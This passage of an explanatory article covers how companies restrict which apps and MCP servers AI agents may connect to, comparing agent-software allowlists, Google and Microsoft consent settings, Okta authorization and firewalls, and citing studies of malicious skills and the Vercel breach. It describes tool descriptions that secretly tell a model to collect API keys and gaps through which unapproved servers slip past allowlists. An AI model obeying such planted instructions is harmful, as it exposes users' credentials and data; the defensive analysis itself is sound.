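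The large numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The software accepts a tool name only if it is identical to one on the list, and the model never had a private key for signing files. As Metere says, the result doesn't depend on how clever the model is. The campaign mainly shows that the code has no obvious bugs, and the tests come from the vendor's own author. The more informative finding was a flaw in an earlier version involving files presented from the wrong host, which led to the eighth check.

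The signature covers a description of the server but not its code or tools. An approved server can therefore misuse its tools, and it can change them later without invalidating the file. Metere leaves both problems to other software. The files don't expire, and there is no way to revoke a signer's stolen key online. If a file lists no hosts, someone could also copy it to another server, although encryption that verifies both sides may prevent this inside a closed network.

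The proposal also works only if server operators take part. According to Metere, public MCP servers, including Google's, don't publish such files because there is no agreed standard. For the Gmail server that prompted the work, Enclawed skips checking the server's file and relies on its own signed description, which contains the server's web address and the tools the agent may use.

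## Where is the list checked, and what does each check cover?

A rule about apps works only where something can refuse the connection. This can happen in four places: the agent's own software, the account provider, the company's identity provider and the network. An identity provider, such as Okta, is the system staff use to sign in to their work services. Each of the four places has its own settings, often under a different administrator, and covers different connections.

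| Check | Who sets the rule | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Administrator of the agent's workspace | Apps and MCP servers that staff add in that product | Other agents, and most personal accounts with the same agent |
| Account provider | Administrator of the company's Google or Microsoft accounts | Any program that requests access to those accounts | Services that keep their data elsewhere |
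| Identity provider | Administrator of staff sign-in | Connectors that the company has set up to rely on it | Connectors that staff sign in to individually |
| Network | Network administrator, or whoever manages the agent's firewall | Traffic from the machines it controls | Traffic between the agent vendor's servers and the app |

### The agent's software

The agent's software has the most detail about a connection, including a server's address or launch command, so it can apply the most precise rules. But a list in one product has no effect in another, even when the same vendor makes both.

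A company that limits apps in ChatGPT hasn't limited them in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the controls on custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT do not directly govern Codex on the command line or in a code editor. Codex has its own policy file, where a company can restrict which MCP servers staff may enable. OpenAI can send that file to every version of Codex, but the administrator still has to keep the two sets of rules consistent.

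Claude Code's allowlist exempts built-in servers and most servers that the company supplies, as described earlier. Anthropic also exempts the Slack tools that a Claude Tag session uses to read a thread and post replies. These exemptions are fairly narrow, because Anthropic or the company chose the servers.

When Claude Code fetches connectors from a user's claude.ai account, it checks them against its lists. Those lists don't apply to connectors that Claude's desktop app passes to its local sessions from inside its own process. An administrator who denies the Slack connector only in Claude Code's settings would block it in the terminal but not in those desktop sessions. To block it there too, she has to change the organisation's settings on claude.ai.

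Claude Code's strictest option, a file called `managed-mcp.json` that limits it to a fixed set of servers, doesn't cover the desktop app's connectors either. For the connections the file does cover, an administrator can test it by trying to add a server with a made-up address. If the file is in force, Claude Code rejects the command before contacting anything.

GitHub's newer lists for Copilot don't yet work everywhere that developers use Copilot. At their release on 6 August 2026, GitHub enforced them in the Copilot app, the command-line tool and VS Code. Twelve days later, GitHub (2026) added the JetBrains code editors. Coverage now looks like this:

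| Where the agent runs | Do the newer lists apply? |
|---|---|
| Copilot's command-line tool | Yes |
| Copilot app | Yes |
| Copilot in VS Code | Yes |
| Copilot in JetBrains editors | Yes |
| Copilot in the cloud | Partly: coverage varies by environment and leaves out servers in custom agent profiles |
| Claude or Codex sessions in VS Code | No, but VS Code turns these off by default when Copilot's managed settings apply |
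| Visual Studio, Eclipse and Xcode | GitHub's table of supported clients doesn't include them |

A repository (a project's store of code) can contain a custom agent profile, which defines a specialised version of Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub checks servers in user and repository settings against the lists, but not servers in these repository profiles. Anyone who can edit such a profile can therefore add a server that the company hasn't approved, unless the cloud agent's firewall stops it.

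The older "Registry only" policy reached Copilot's command-line tool in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026), but GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* states that it doesn't apply to cloud agents. A product may also display a list without enforcing it. When VS Code's stable release began to enforce the registry policy, Visual Studio showed developers which servers were approved but let all the others run, according to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*.

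VS Code can also host agents from other companies. According to Microsoft, Claude and Codex sessions can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both agents by default when those settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can turn either agent back on, but its sessions then run without Copilot's controls on MCP servers. On GitHub's website, Claude and Codex have separate policies from Copilot's, so switching off Copilot's cloud agent leaves the other two available.

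Coverage also depends on the person's licence. GitHub (2026) enforces the settings file for people whose Copilot Business or Enterprise licence comes from the company. GitHub warns that someone who pays for their own Copilot Pro+ licence and has access to the company's repositories can use the cloud agent there without the company's restrictions. To prevent this, the company has to disable the agent in those repositories.

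### Google Workspace

An account provider can refuse to issue a token no matter which agent requests it or where the employee is, so its check is the broadest one on the data it holds.

Google Workspace administrators can give each app one of four access levels. The effect of a level depends on a separate setting that makes each Google service, such as Gmail or Calendar, restricted or unrestricted.

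| Access level | Unrestricted services | Restricted services |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Full access | Full access |
| Specific Google data | Only the scopes the administrator chose | Only the scopes the administrator chose |
| Limited | Full access | No access |
| Blocked | No access | No access |
| None set, with the default for unconfigured apps | Full access | No access |

"Full access" here means that the app may request any scope for the service.

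The last row shows that, by default, an app nobody has reviewed can reach as much as a Limited app. The two stricter settings for unconfigured apps, described earlier, apply whether or not the administrator has restricted any services.

For Gmail, Drive, Docs and Chat, an administrator can choose to restrict only the scopes that Google considers high-risk. Gmail has nine such scopes, including those for reading and sending messages. In Drive, this option lets an unreviewed app open the files a user picks for it, but no others.

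The "Specific Google data" option suits an agent that needs only part of an account. For example, an administrator could let a scheduling agent read calendars and nothing else. This option limits the token itself, unlike an action control in the agent's own settings, so the limit still applies if someone steals the token.

When an administrator restricts a service, Google also revokes the existing tokens of apps the administrator hasn't trusted, and those apps stop working. Changes to the setting for unconfigured apps can take up to 24 hours to apply.

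A department's own setting stays in force when the company-wide setting later changes. If an administrator trusts an agent for the sales department and then blocks it for the whole company, the sales department can still use it. To block it there, she has to change the department's setting too.

Google can allow or block only the requests that reach it. If an employee connects an agent to Notion with a Notion password, her Workspace administrator's list does not cover that connection. Google also recognises a program by its client ID, which has the limits described in the previous section. If a vendor uses the same ID for all its customers, an administrator who trusts an agent for the company's workspace also lets staff connect their work accounts to personal subscriptions.

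### Microsoft Entra

Google's settings apply first to the app, while Microsoft's default applies first to the permissions an app requests. In Entra, a consent policy determines which permissions an employee can grant to a third-party app herself. An administrator has to consent to any others.

An organisation can block user consent altogether, write its own policy, or use one that Microsoft manages. It can also let staff grant only low-impact permissions. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) describes this last option in the writer's own organisation, where he chose to let staff consent to an app that reads their basic profile but not one that reads their files.

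Microsoft has tightened its managed policy three times since mid-2025:

- **August 2025.** Microsoft (2025) stopped users from consenting by default to third-party apps that access their files and sites. The change covered four permissions, for reading or editing files and SharePoint sites, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*.
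- **October to November 2025.** Microsoft added 20 permissions for mail, calendars and other content in Exchange and Teams. AdminDroid, a vendor of administration software, lists the permissions to read and change mail among them, and says that the rule also covers older mail protocols such as IMAP and POP.
- **June to July 2026.** Microsoft added eight permissions for contacts, people and tasks.

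The policy now requires an administrator's consent for most of what an office agent would read. As the newsletter adversarylab points out, Microsoft has moved the decision from the user to the administrator, who can still approve the app.

The changes also have large gaps. They don't affect organisations with their own consent policies, so a company that wrote a permissive policy in 2023 may still have it. They don't withdraw consent that users have already given either, so an employee who connected her mailbox to an agent in September 2025 can keep using the agent, although AdminDroid says it would need an administrator's consent if it requested further permissions. Restricting a Google service, by comparison, cuts off untrusted apps that are already connected.

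There is also an exception for popular mail clients. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* describes an option that lets users keep consenting to them under a second Microsoft-managed policy. According to adversarylab, administrators can add other apps they trust to that policy. If they added an agent, staff could use it without an individual review.

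Microsoft automatically updates the conditions of its recommended policy, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation. Organisations on that policy therefore receive new restrictions without doing anything. The disadvantage is that a new employee may be unable to connect a task manager that her colleague connected a month earlier, even though nobody at the company decided to block it.

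### The identity provider

Entra is an identity provider and also controls consent to Microsoft data. Many companies use a separate provider, such as Okta, to sign staff in to services from several vendors. With enterprise-managed authorization, the same provider can control who gets a connector to an AI agent.

Claude's version is the beta feature mentioned earlier, and it works only with Okta. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes how to set it up:

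1. The administrator enables managed authorization in Okta and in the connector's own settings, and tests the link from Claude.
2. She chooses which roles will receive the connector. She might start with one team and add the others later.
3. She chooses the scopes that Claude may request, and can narrow them further for individual roles.
4. When an employee in one of those roles first logs in, Okta issues an authorization based on her groups and roles. Claude relays it to the connector, and she doesn't have to approve each app in her browser.

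This helps most when an employee leaves. If the company removes her from Okta, she loses access to every connector that relies on it, and nobody has to find each connection separately. A session that is already open may last until its access token expires or someone revokes it.

Anthropic lists seven apps that support the feature so far: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Slack is to follow. None of the seven is a mail service. Other MCP providers can add support, but until they do, Okta is not involved in authorising their connections to Claude.

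Even with a supported connector, an employee may still be able to connect after an attempt through Okta fails. An administrator can leave ordinary browser sign-in on alongside managed authorization, and if the managed route fails, Claude asks the employee to sign in individually. This fallback keeps people working when Okta has a fault, but an administrator who wants Okta's decision to be final has to require managed authorization for that connector.

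Staff can add personal connectors beyond those the company provides, so enterprise-managed authorization is mainly a way to grant and revoke approved connections. To keep out unapproved apps, the company still needs an allowlist in Claude itself.

### The network

A firewall can block a connection based on its destination, even if someone has altered the agent's configuration. It is most useful when the company controls the machine the agent runs on.

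Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall of this kind. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that an organisation can turn it on for every repository, list the hosts the agent may reach, and decide whether repository administrators may add others. By default, these settings are left to each repository, so an organisation that wants one rule for all its repositories has to set it.

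The firewall can close the gap left by custom agent profiles by blocking a domain that a server in the profile needs to start. This works only if no approved tool needs the same domain. For example, a company that allows a public package registry for ordinary programming may also let the agent download an unapproved server from it.

On a developer's own computer, Copilot can run local MCP servers in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can use. An administrator can block all outbound traffic from the sandbox or use a built-in proxy to permit only certain hosts. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox prevents programs from bypassing the proxy. On Windows, it relies on each program to follow the proxy settings, so a malicious server could ignore them. Remote servers don't run in the sandbox.

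A company's firewall is much less useful against an agent that runs in the vendor's cloud. OpenAI sends all app traffic from its own range of internet addresses, so when an employee asks ChatGPT to search Google Drive, the request travels from OpenAI to Google without crossing the company's network. The company could block ChatGPT entirely on its network, but it generally can't allow ChatGPT and use a firewall to stop it from reading Drive.

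If the company runs the app, it can configure the app's MCP server to accept connections only from OpenAI's IP addresses or to require a certificate that ChatGPT presents. Either check helps keep out other programs. However, the certificate identifies ChatGPT, not the person using it, so the server still has to verify the user's token and permissions.

### Keeping work accounts out of personal workspaces

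Suppose a company approves Claude for work and connects it to Gmail. An employee also has a personal Claude account, where the company's settings don't apply. If she connects her work Gmail to it, company mail moves into an account that her employer can't inspect or close.

The AI vendor can prevent this because it runs both accounts. The company first proves to the vendor that it owns its email domain, such as example.com. When anyone later connects an app, the vendor checks the email address of the app account they signed in to. If the address is at example.com, the vendor accepts the connection only from one of the company's workspaces.

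OpenAI calls its version domain claiming. After the user signs in to the app, OpenAI compares the domain of the app account with the domains that organisations have claimed. If another organisation has claimed the domain, OpenAI invalidates the authorisation. An employee who tries to connect the company's SharePoint to her personal ChatGPT workspace gets a message directing her to the company's workspace. OpenAI blocks the connection even if she registered for ChatGPT with a private email address, because it checks the domain of her SharePoint account.

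Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a similar setting for 21 connectors, including Gmail, Google Drive, Microsoft 365, Slack and Notion. To use it, a company needs Claude's Enterprise plan and at least one verified domain. The setting applies only to new connections, so a work mailbox that someone has already connected to a personal account stays connected. Administrators aren't notified when Claude refuses a connection, so they can't use refusals to find out who is trying to connect.

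Claude's check also depends on the app sharing the account's identity. If the app doesn't share it, Claude allows the connection. Anthropic gives some educational Canva accounts as an example. This is the reverse of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But refusing every account without a visible identity would also stop people with no link to the company from using their own apps.

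Anthropic describes the setting as protection against accidents, not deliberate data transfers. An employee could still download a file and upload it to her personal account. The setting also doesn't stop people from connecting a personal Gmail account to the company's Claude workspace, which would bring private mail into a workspace the employer manages.

### A work mailbox and an agent the company doesn't manage

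An accountant whose company uses Google Workspace might sign up at home for an AI agent her company doesn't know about and connect it to her work Gmail, hoping to clear a backlog.

The agent's software won't apply her company's allowlist, because that list belongs to other products. A verified-domain restriction could stop her only if this vendor offers one and her company has set it up. A company can't set one up in advance with every vendor, so it has probably covered only the few whose agents it already uses.

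The agent needs a token from Google to connect to the accountant's mailbox. Google will refuse to issue one if the administrator has restricted Gmail or its high-risk scopes, or has chosen either of the stricter settings for unconfigured apps. If Gmail is unrestricted and the setting for unconfigured apps is the default, Google will show the accountant a consent screen and issue the token if she agrees.

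Okta may sign her in to Google if the company has linked the two, though a separate rule, such as one that accepts only company laptops, could stop her at that point. Enterprise-managed authorization can't stop her, because it works only for connectors that the company has set up in its own workspace. The office firewall doesn't apply to her home connection. If she had signed up at work, the firewall could have blocked the agent's website, but only if the site was already on a blocklist or the company let staff visit only approved sites.

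If a company uses the recommended Microsoft-managed consent policy, an employee who tried to connect an agent to her Microsoft work mailbox today would need an administrator's consent before the agent could read her mail. Before the policy changed in late 2025, she could have consented herself, and the agent would still have access now.

The case changes if the company already uses the same agent. Suppose the accountant's administrator has marked ChatGPT as Trusted, and she connects her work Gmail to a personal ChatGPT account. If ChatGPT presents the same client ID for personal and company accounts, Google's check has no basis for blocking the connection. OpenAI's domain claiming can still block it if the company has claimed its domain. Approving an agent at the account provider can make it easier to connect work data to personal accounts with that agent, so a company should set up the vendor's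 domain restriction before approving the agent.

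## What goes wrong when any app may connect?

In open mode, the user alone decides whether an app is safe to connect. She usually knows only what she has read in a catalogue or on the app's website, and she is thinking about the job she wants done. The app may be malicious, or its developer may have secured it badly. She may also grant a legitimate app more access than the job needs, or forget that she connected it.

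### Malicious entries in public catalogues

The largest counts of malicious entries are for skills, not MCP servers. A skill is a package of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts, that runs on the user's computer with the user's privileges. Strangers publish both skills and MCP servers in public catalogues.

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two catalogues that index public GitHub projects without vetting them. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. In these tests, 762 skills behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the collection. The catalogues removed all 157 after the team reported them.

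Users could not have identified the harmful skills by their names. One called "math-calculator" let a stranger control the user's computer, and another called "email" secretly copied every message to an attacker.

One actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, produced 54.1 percent of the malicious skills. Without that actor, the rate would have been about 0.07 percent, so it depends heavily on how active a few people are. The measured rate is also a lower bound. The team rechecked 413 suspicious skills that it hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9 percent were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold and 93.2 percent contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test.

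*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) later found a similar rate of malicious skills among 134,934 from three marketplaces. Its detector uses a small language model to find the five passages in each skill that read most like important instructions, and a larger model then judges those passages. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious, about 0.1 percent of all the skills searched. The rate ranged from zero among 2,512 skills at Skills.sh to 48 among 30,228 at Clawhub.

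Of the 131, 82 posed as ordinary tools. One offered to back up credentials securely but uploaded the user's private keys to an attacker. The count of 131 is probably low too, because the reviewers couldn't settle another 121 cases and the detector, at the setting used for the scan, caught only 52 percent of malicious skills in a laboratory test.

If 0.16 percent of entries are malicious, someone who picks five at random has a 0.8 percent chance of picking a malicious one. A company where 500 employees each pick five should expect about four malicious picks. These estimates assume random choice, which isn't how people pick. A fake version of a famous product may attract more users than a typical entry, and many entries probably have no users at all. Attackers can also word a tool's name and description so that agents choose it over competing tools, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in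 *MCPGuard*, a survey of attacks on MCP servers and defences against them.

### Can users spot a bad server?

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, tested this with 20 people, most of them students, researchers or developers. The team built an imitation catalogue of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked the participants to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. They chose about three each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. Three servers chosen at random would include a malicious one 71 percent of the time, so the participants did no better than chance.

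The team then told them that four of the servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. One person found all four, and eight found none. The eight included a developer with a security background and at least three years' experience.

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the model receives the full description of each tool, but the host application may show the user a shorter version. A user could approve a weather tool without seeing the paragraph that tells the model to collect her API keys, the credentials programs use to access services. Such a description can also affect how the agent uses other connected apps.

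Habit makes this worse. Nine participants admitted they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five had got used to approving tool calls automatically. At least 14 said star ratings, verified icons and similar signs made them more trusting.

The experiment had only 20 participants, recruited through universities, research institutes and participants' own contacts. They knew that the servers were not for real use, so they may have been less careful than usual. But most office workers know less about software than this group did. Only two participants had no experience in AI or software engineering, and neither found any malicious servers.

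The team also tested five models of the time against malicious servers, and the models carried out the attacker's task in about two-thirds of attempts. Vendors have since replaced those models, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

### What a directory review covers

Users who can't judge an app themselves may rely on the catalogue to have vetted it. Song and colleagues tested three popular catalogues, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama, by submitting a weather server with a suspicious function hidden in its code. The function was harmless, but they disclosed in the documentation that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three catalogues listed it without a warning, and Glama labelled it safe.

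A scanner would have correctly found no harmful code. But the test does show that either nobody at the three catalogues read the documentation or nobody acted on it. It involved one server in mid-2025, and the catalogues may have tightened their checks since. They also linked to the project on GitHub instead of keeping their own copy, so a developer could change the code after the listing went up.

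Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is general. They write that marketplaces and hosting companies commonly lack security teams with AI expertise, and that no shared system exists for vetting MCP servers. They give no sample or counts, so this is expert opinion. Some of them work at Tencent, which makes one of the scanners their survey recommends.

Even a catalogue that scans its entries may miss most of the malicious ones. When Etteib and colleagues tried two existing products on 65 malicious skills, SkillSpector detected 13 and Cisco's Skill Scanner detected 10. The team's own methods had flagged the skills in the sample, which favours their detector in the comparison, but each product still missed at least four out of five. Cost is a weak reason not to scan, since the larger model's share of the work on all 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34.

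The companies that make agents are fairly open about the limits of their checks. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but states that it doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server. A listed connector therefore met the criteria when Anthropic reviewed it, but that doesn't mean anyone searched its code for flaws.

OpenAI does not vet or certify the custom MCP apps that customers add to ChatGPT, but it screens MCP prompts against its policies, checks actions that could change data, moderates tool calls, and blocks domains it knows to be malicious. In business and enterprise workspaces, only owners and administrators can add custom apps, and OpenAI advises them not to connect a server unless they know and fully trust the application behind it.

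| Where the user finds the app | What its operator checks |
|---|---|
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com (January 2026) | Nothing: they index public projects |
| MCP.so (June 2025) | Showed no security label |
| Smithery.ai (June 2025) | Marked servers that automated tools had scanned |
| Glama (June 2025) | Gave every server a security label |
| Anthropic's directory | Listing criteria, without a security audit |
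| Custom app in ChatGPT | No vetting of the app, but some screening of its traffic |

A proper review takes more work. For a plugin that includes MCP servers or scripts, OpenAI suggests checking which commands they start, which credentials they need, which network addresses they contact, and which events trigger the scripts. Few people would do all this before trying a calendar tool.

### Honest apps with weak security

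A well-meaning app developer can still leave users' accounts open to attack. The best evidence is a study of remote MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found at least one sign-in flaw in every server it tested in full. The team found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. A manual check of 100 of these found one that didn't belong.

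Apart from the servers that required no sign-in, 29 percent of the total relied on a fixed key or token, and 30.45 percent used OAuth. Among the 119 OAuth servers that the team tested in full, these three flaws were the most common:

- **Open registration.** On 114 servers, anyone could register a new client and choose any return address for the temporary code. An attacker who persuades a user to approve such a client receives the code.
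- **No one-time secret.** On 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken the secret that stops a thief from redeeming a stolen code.
- **Hidden destination.** The consent pages of 72 servers didn't show where the code would go.

The flaws make each other worse. If a server has all three, an attacker can have the code sent to himself and redeem it, and the user can't spot the strange address. A user who knew to look could notice that the consent page shows no address, but she can't see how the server registers clients or whether it requires the secret.

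Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to haste. The protocol went from no sign-in requirements to detailed OAuth rules within about a year, and many developers appear to have built only what they needed to make connections work.

Some servers also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports security tests on about 640 publicly reachable servers. Of 464 that responded in one round, 193 were unreachable about three days later, which suggests that many were temporary projects on shared hosting. If a server held a token for a user's account, its disappearance wouldn't revoke the token, and the user might have nobody to ask what happened to it.

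### Too much access for too long

Most research on skills focuses on whether they are malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) considers access separately from intent, because a skill that isn't malicious can still be a risk if it has excessive authority. The same applies to apps. Suppose a scheduling app needs to see when someone is free, but its developer also asks for permission to read, send and delete mail because a later version might use it. Even if the developer never misuses that permission, a thief who copied the app's token could.

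An administrator who reviewed the app might notice the extra scopes and refuse them. In open mode, the user first sees them on the consent screen, after she has decided she wants the app, and refusing them may mean giving it up.

An employee might connect an agent during a free trial, use it twice and never again. Unless she disconnects it, the developer's refresh token may keep working for months or years. SecurityBrief UK reports that connections between company accounts and AI software often persist long after someone sets them up, and that central security teams largely can't see them.

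A forgotten connection still carries risk but no longer has any benefit. It also makes an incident harder to handle, because a company that reads about a breach at a small AI developer may not know that one of its own employees had an account there.

### The employee grant that exposed Vercel

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that an employee had connected to a work account. The tool came from Context AI, a small company that had released a consumer product, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other apps.

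Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) states that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026, Context AI discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the consumer product. It concluded only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen some consumer users' OAuth tokens.

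According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Environment variables often include passwords and API keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the software packages it publishes.

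Vercel was not a Context AI customer; the connection existed because an employee had signed up individually. Context AI points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. Vercel stresses that the breach began at Context AI and may have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. Each company has a reason to emphasise the other's part, but their accounts are consistent. The attacker got the token through Context AI's weak security and could use it to reach Vercel's systems only because of the access the employee had granted.

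Neither statement lists the scopes behind "Allow All", so it's hard to say how much a narrower grant would have helped. An allowlist at the account provider would probably have prevented the connection. If Vercel's administrator had set Google Workspace to refuse unreviewed apps, Google would have issued the token only if someone had approved Context AI first. A list inside ChatGPT or Claude would have made no difference, because the employee was using another company's agent. A blocklist would have worked only if someone had distrusted Context AI before the employee signed up.

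### When open mode is reasonable

Open mode lets people try any tool as soon as they hear of it, and there are many. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes 414,733 records collected from 17 marketplaces for MCP servers. The same server can appear in several marketplaces, but even a tenth as many servers would be far more than any company could review, so every allowlist leaves out useful tools that nobody has examined.

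The low rates of malicious skills also favour open mode, at least for accounts that matter little. If 0.16 percent of unlisted apps are malicious, then by the formula given earlier, refusing unlisted apps by default is better only when the harm from connecting a malicious app is more than about 620 times the loss from going without a useful one. If a useful app is worth $100 to the user, the harm would have to exceed about $62,000.

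Open mode is clearly the better choice for a student trying out an agent with a new, empty account, where the worst result may be an hour spent deleting the account and opening another. For the accountant's work mailbox in the previous section, a single theft of customers' records could cost more than $62,000. The formula also makes open mode look slightly better than it is, because the 0.16 percent counts only malicious entries. It would not have included Context AI's product, but an attacker still got into Vercel through it.

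So the argument depends on what the agent can reach through the connection, which people easily underestimate. A personal mailbox that contains only newsletters may still receive password-reset links for its owner's bank and shopping accounts. A local MCP server may be able to read every file on the computer, even if the account it connects to is unimportant. The Vercel employee was using a tool for making documents and slides, which doesn't seem likely to expose customers' credentials.

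Open mode is reasonable when the account holds nobody's private data, can't spend money, and doesn't help anyone get into other accounts. A local server should also run in a sandbox or on a spare machine. A developer who wants to test an unfamiliar server could open a new account, fill it with invented data, and delete both the account and the connection afterwards. If the server proves useful, she can ask her company to approve it for real work.

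She does have to delete the test accounts, though, because they tend to end up holding real data once the tool works well, perhaps when a colleague shares a genuine contract to see how the agent handles it. The account is then worth stealing, and any app she connected while it was empty can still access it.

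## What goes wrong when only named apps are blocked?

A company can keep most of the freedom of open mode by blocking only the apps it knows to be dangerous. But this doesn't stop a malicious app until someone recognises it, and by then staff may have connected it many times.

### Why the block comes late

After someone publishes a malicious app, someone has to notice that it does harm, someone has to decide that the evidence justifies a block, and an administrator has to add the app to the blocklist. Staff can keep connecting the app until the administrator adds it.

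People are slow to notice a malicious app because it usually does its advertised job too. A mail assistant that secretly copies messages still sorts the mail, so its users have no reason to complain. The evidence may also be incomplete at first, as it was when Context AI discovered its intruder.

Suppose a malicious app gains three new connections a day in a large company, and the company blocks it after 30 days. By then the app has 90 connections, and the block prevents only new ones.

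The oldest of those connections has been open for a month and the newest for a few hours, with an average of 15 days. The total is 90 × 15 = 1,350 days of access. If the company had found the app in 15 days, it would have had 45 connections with an average age of 7.5 days, or about 338 days of access, so halving the delay cuts the total by three quarters.

### How long detection takes

The closest measurements are of browser extensions, phishing sites and software packages. The last column of the table uses the illustration's rate of three connections a day.

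| What researchers timed | Period | Median | Connections by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Chrome extensions, from publication to removal | 2020–2024 | 282 days | 846 |
| Phishing domains that attackers registered, from registration to blocklisting | 2021–2024 | 16.3 days | 49 |
| Malicious versions of existing packages, from publication to removal | 2018–2026 | 3.1 hours | Fewer than 1 |

Browser extensions are the closest comparison to agent apps, because people choose them from a catalogue and give them lasting access. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) crawled the Chrome Web Store daily for four years, collecting 366,617 extensions and the labels Google gave to those it removed. Google removed at most 13 percent of rule-breaking extensions within a month. The median time to removal was 581 days, but many of these extensions only cluttered the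 store with wallpapers, so a figure for malware alone would be a better guide. The data end in March 2024, and Google may have become faster since.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) covers 690,502 phishing domains and gives registration dates for about three quarters of them. The median time from registration to detection may overstate the danger, because an attacker can register a domain and leave it unused for a while. Some domains took far longer than the median, and the average was 206 days. The median also differed by the organization being imitated. It was 1.4 days for fake US Postal Service sites and 440 days for fake Microsoft sites.

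Blocklists can also take days to add a bad domain that another list already includes. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, was generally first to list a domain, and four other blocklists added the same domains a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days later. Domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection.

The packages in the table are a special case. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious versions of existing packages. None of the versions with a known removal time stayed up longer than 2.5 days. But many of these packages were popular, so many people could notice a problem, and the incidents come from public write-ups, which exclude any that nobody discovered.

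Obscure packages can last much longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and remained on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages, from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. By then, it had 37,100 downloads.

The package figures apply fairly directly to local MCP servers, because many of them are packages from the same catalogues. An attacker who tampers with a famous server may have only hours before someone notices, while a malicious server that few people have heard of could go unnoticed for years. Malicious remote servers are probably harder to catch than either, because outsiders can't inspect their code and an operator can steal from a few users while treating the rest honestly.

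A waiting period helps when detection is fast. Santos-Grueiro calculates that refusing every package version less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. A company in blocklist mode could also refuse new apps for a week. This would help little if malicious apps last as long as malicious extensions do, and it works only if other people try the apps first.

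### New names for the same app

Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and shared the same code. LayerX, the security company that found them in February 2026, attributes them to a single operation. Fifteen of the extensions read messages in Gmail, and together the 30 had more than 260,000 users.

Google removed one of the extensions on 6 February 2025. Two weeks later the operator uploaded an identical copy under a new name and ID, and the copy gained 50,000 installations. A company that had blocked only the first ID would not have blocked the copy.

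All 30 extensions sent data to subdomains of one domain, so a company that knew the domain could have blocked them all at once, but this would have worked only for a time. According to SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions*, the security company DomainTools later linked seven extensions on new domains to the same operator. The seven had a total of 134,000 installations, and one appeared to be an old extension under a new name.

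Another of the seven, an app that generates login codes, was hard to judge. It requested more access than it needed and contained an unused component that could relay data to the operator, but the researchers found no openly malicious function. An administrator who blocks only proven threats would not have blocked it.

Even a store with full records of what it has banned can miss copies, and an ordinary company has far less information. Moreno and colleagues found 17,021 extensions still in the Chrome Web Store that probably broke its rules, and 86 percent were identical or nearly identical to ones Google had already removed. Eleven percent came from publishers whose extensions Google had taken down before.

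### Other routes to the same service

A service that isn't trying to evade a block can also remain reachable, because each blocklist entry covers only one route to it. A company that blocks Notion's connector in ChatGPT hasn't blocked a third party's MCP server that reads Notion, or an automation service that passes data between Notion and other apps. The company also has to set separate rules for Codex.

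Vendors sometimes move an app's actions into another app, where a block on the first app may not cover them. OpenAI used to list Google Docs, Sheets and Slides as separate apps in ChatGPT but now offers their actions through the Google Drive app. On the Business plan these actions are on by default, so a company that blocked Sheets but left Drive open should check whether ChatGPT can now edit spreadsheets through Drive. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, the actions stay off until an administrator enables them.

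An allowlist would block the third party's server and the automation service unless someone had approved them. It wouldn't block Google Drive if Drive was already on the list.

### A list without an end

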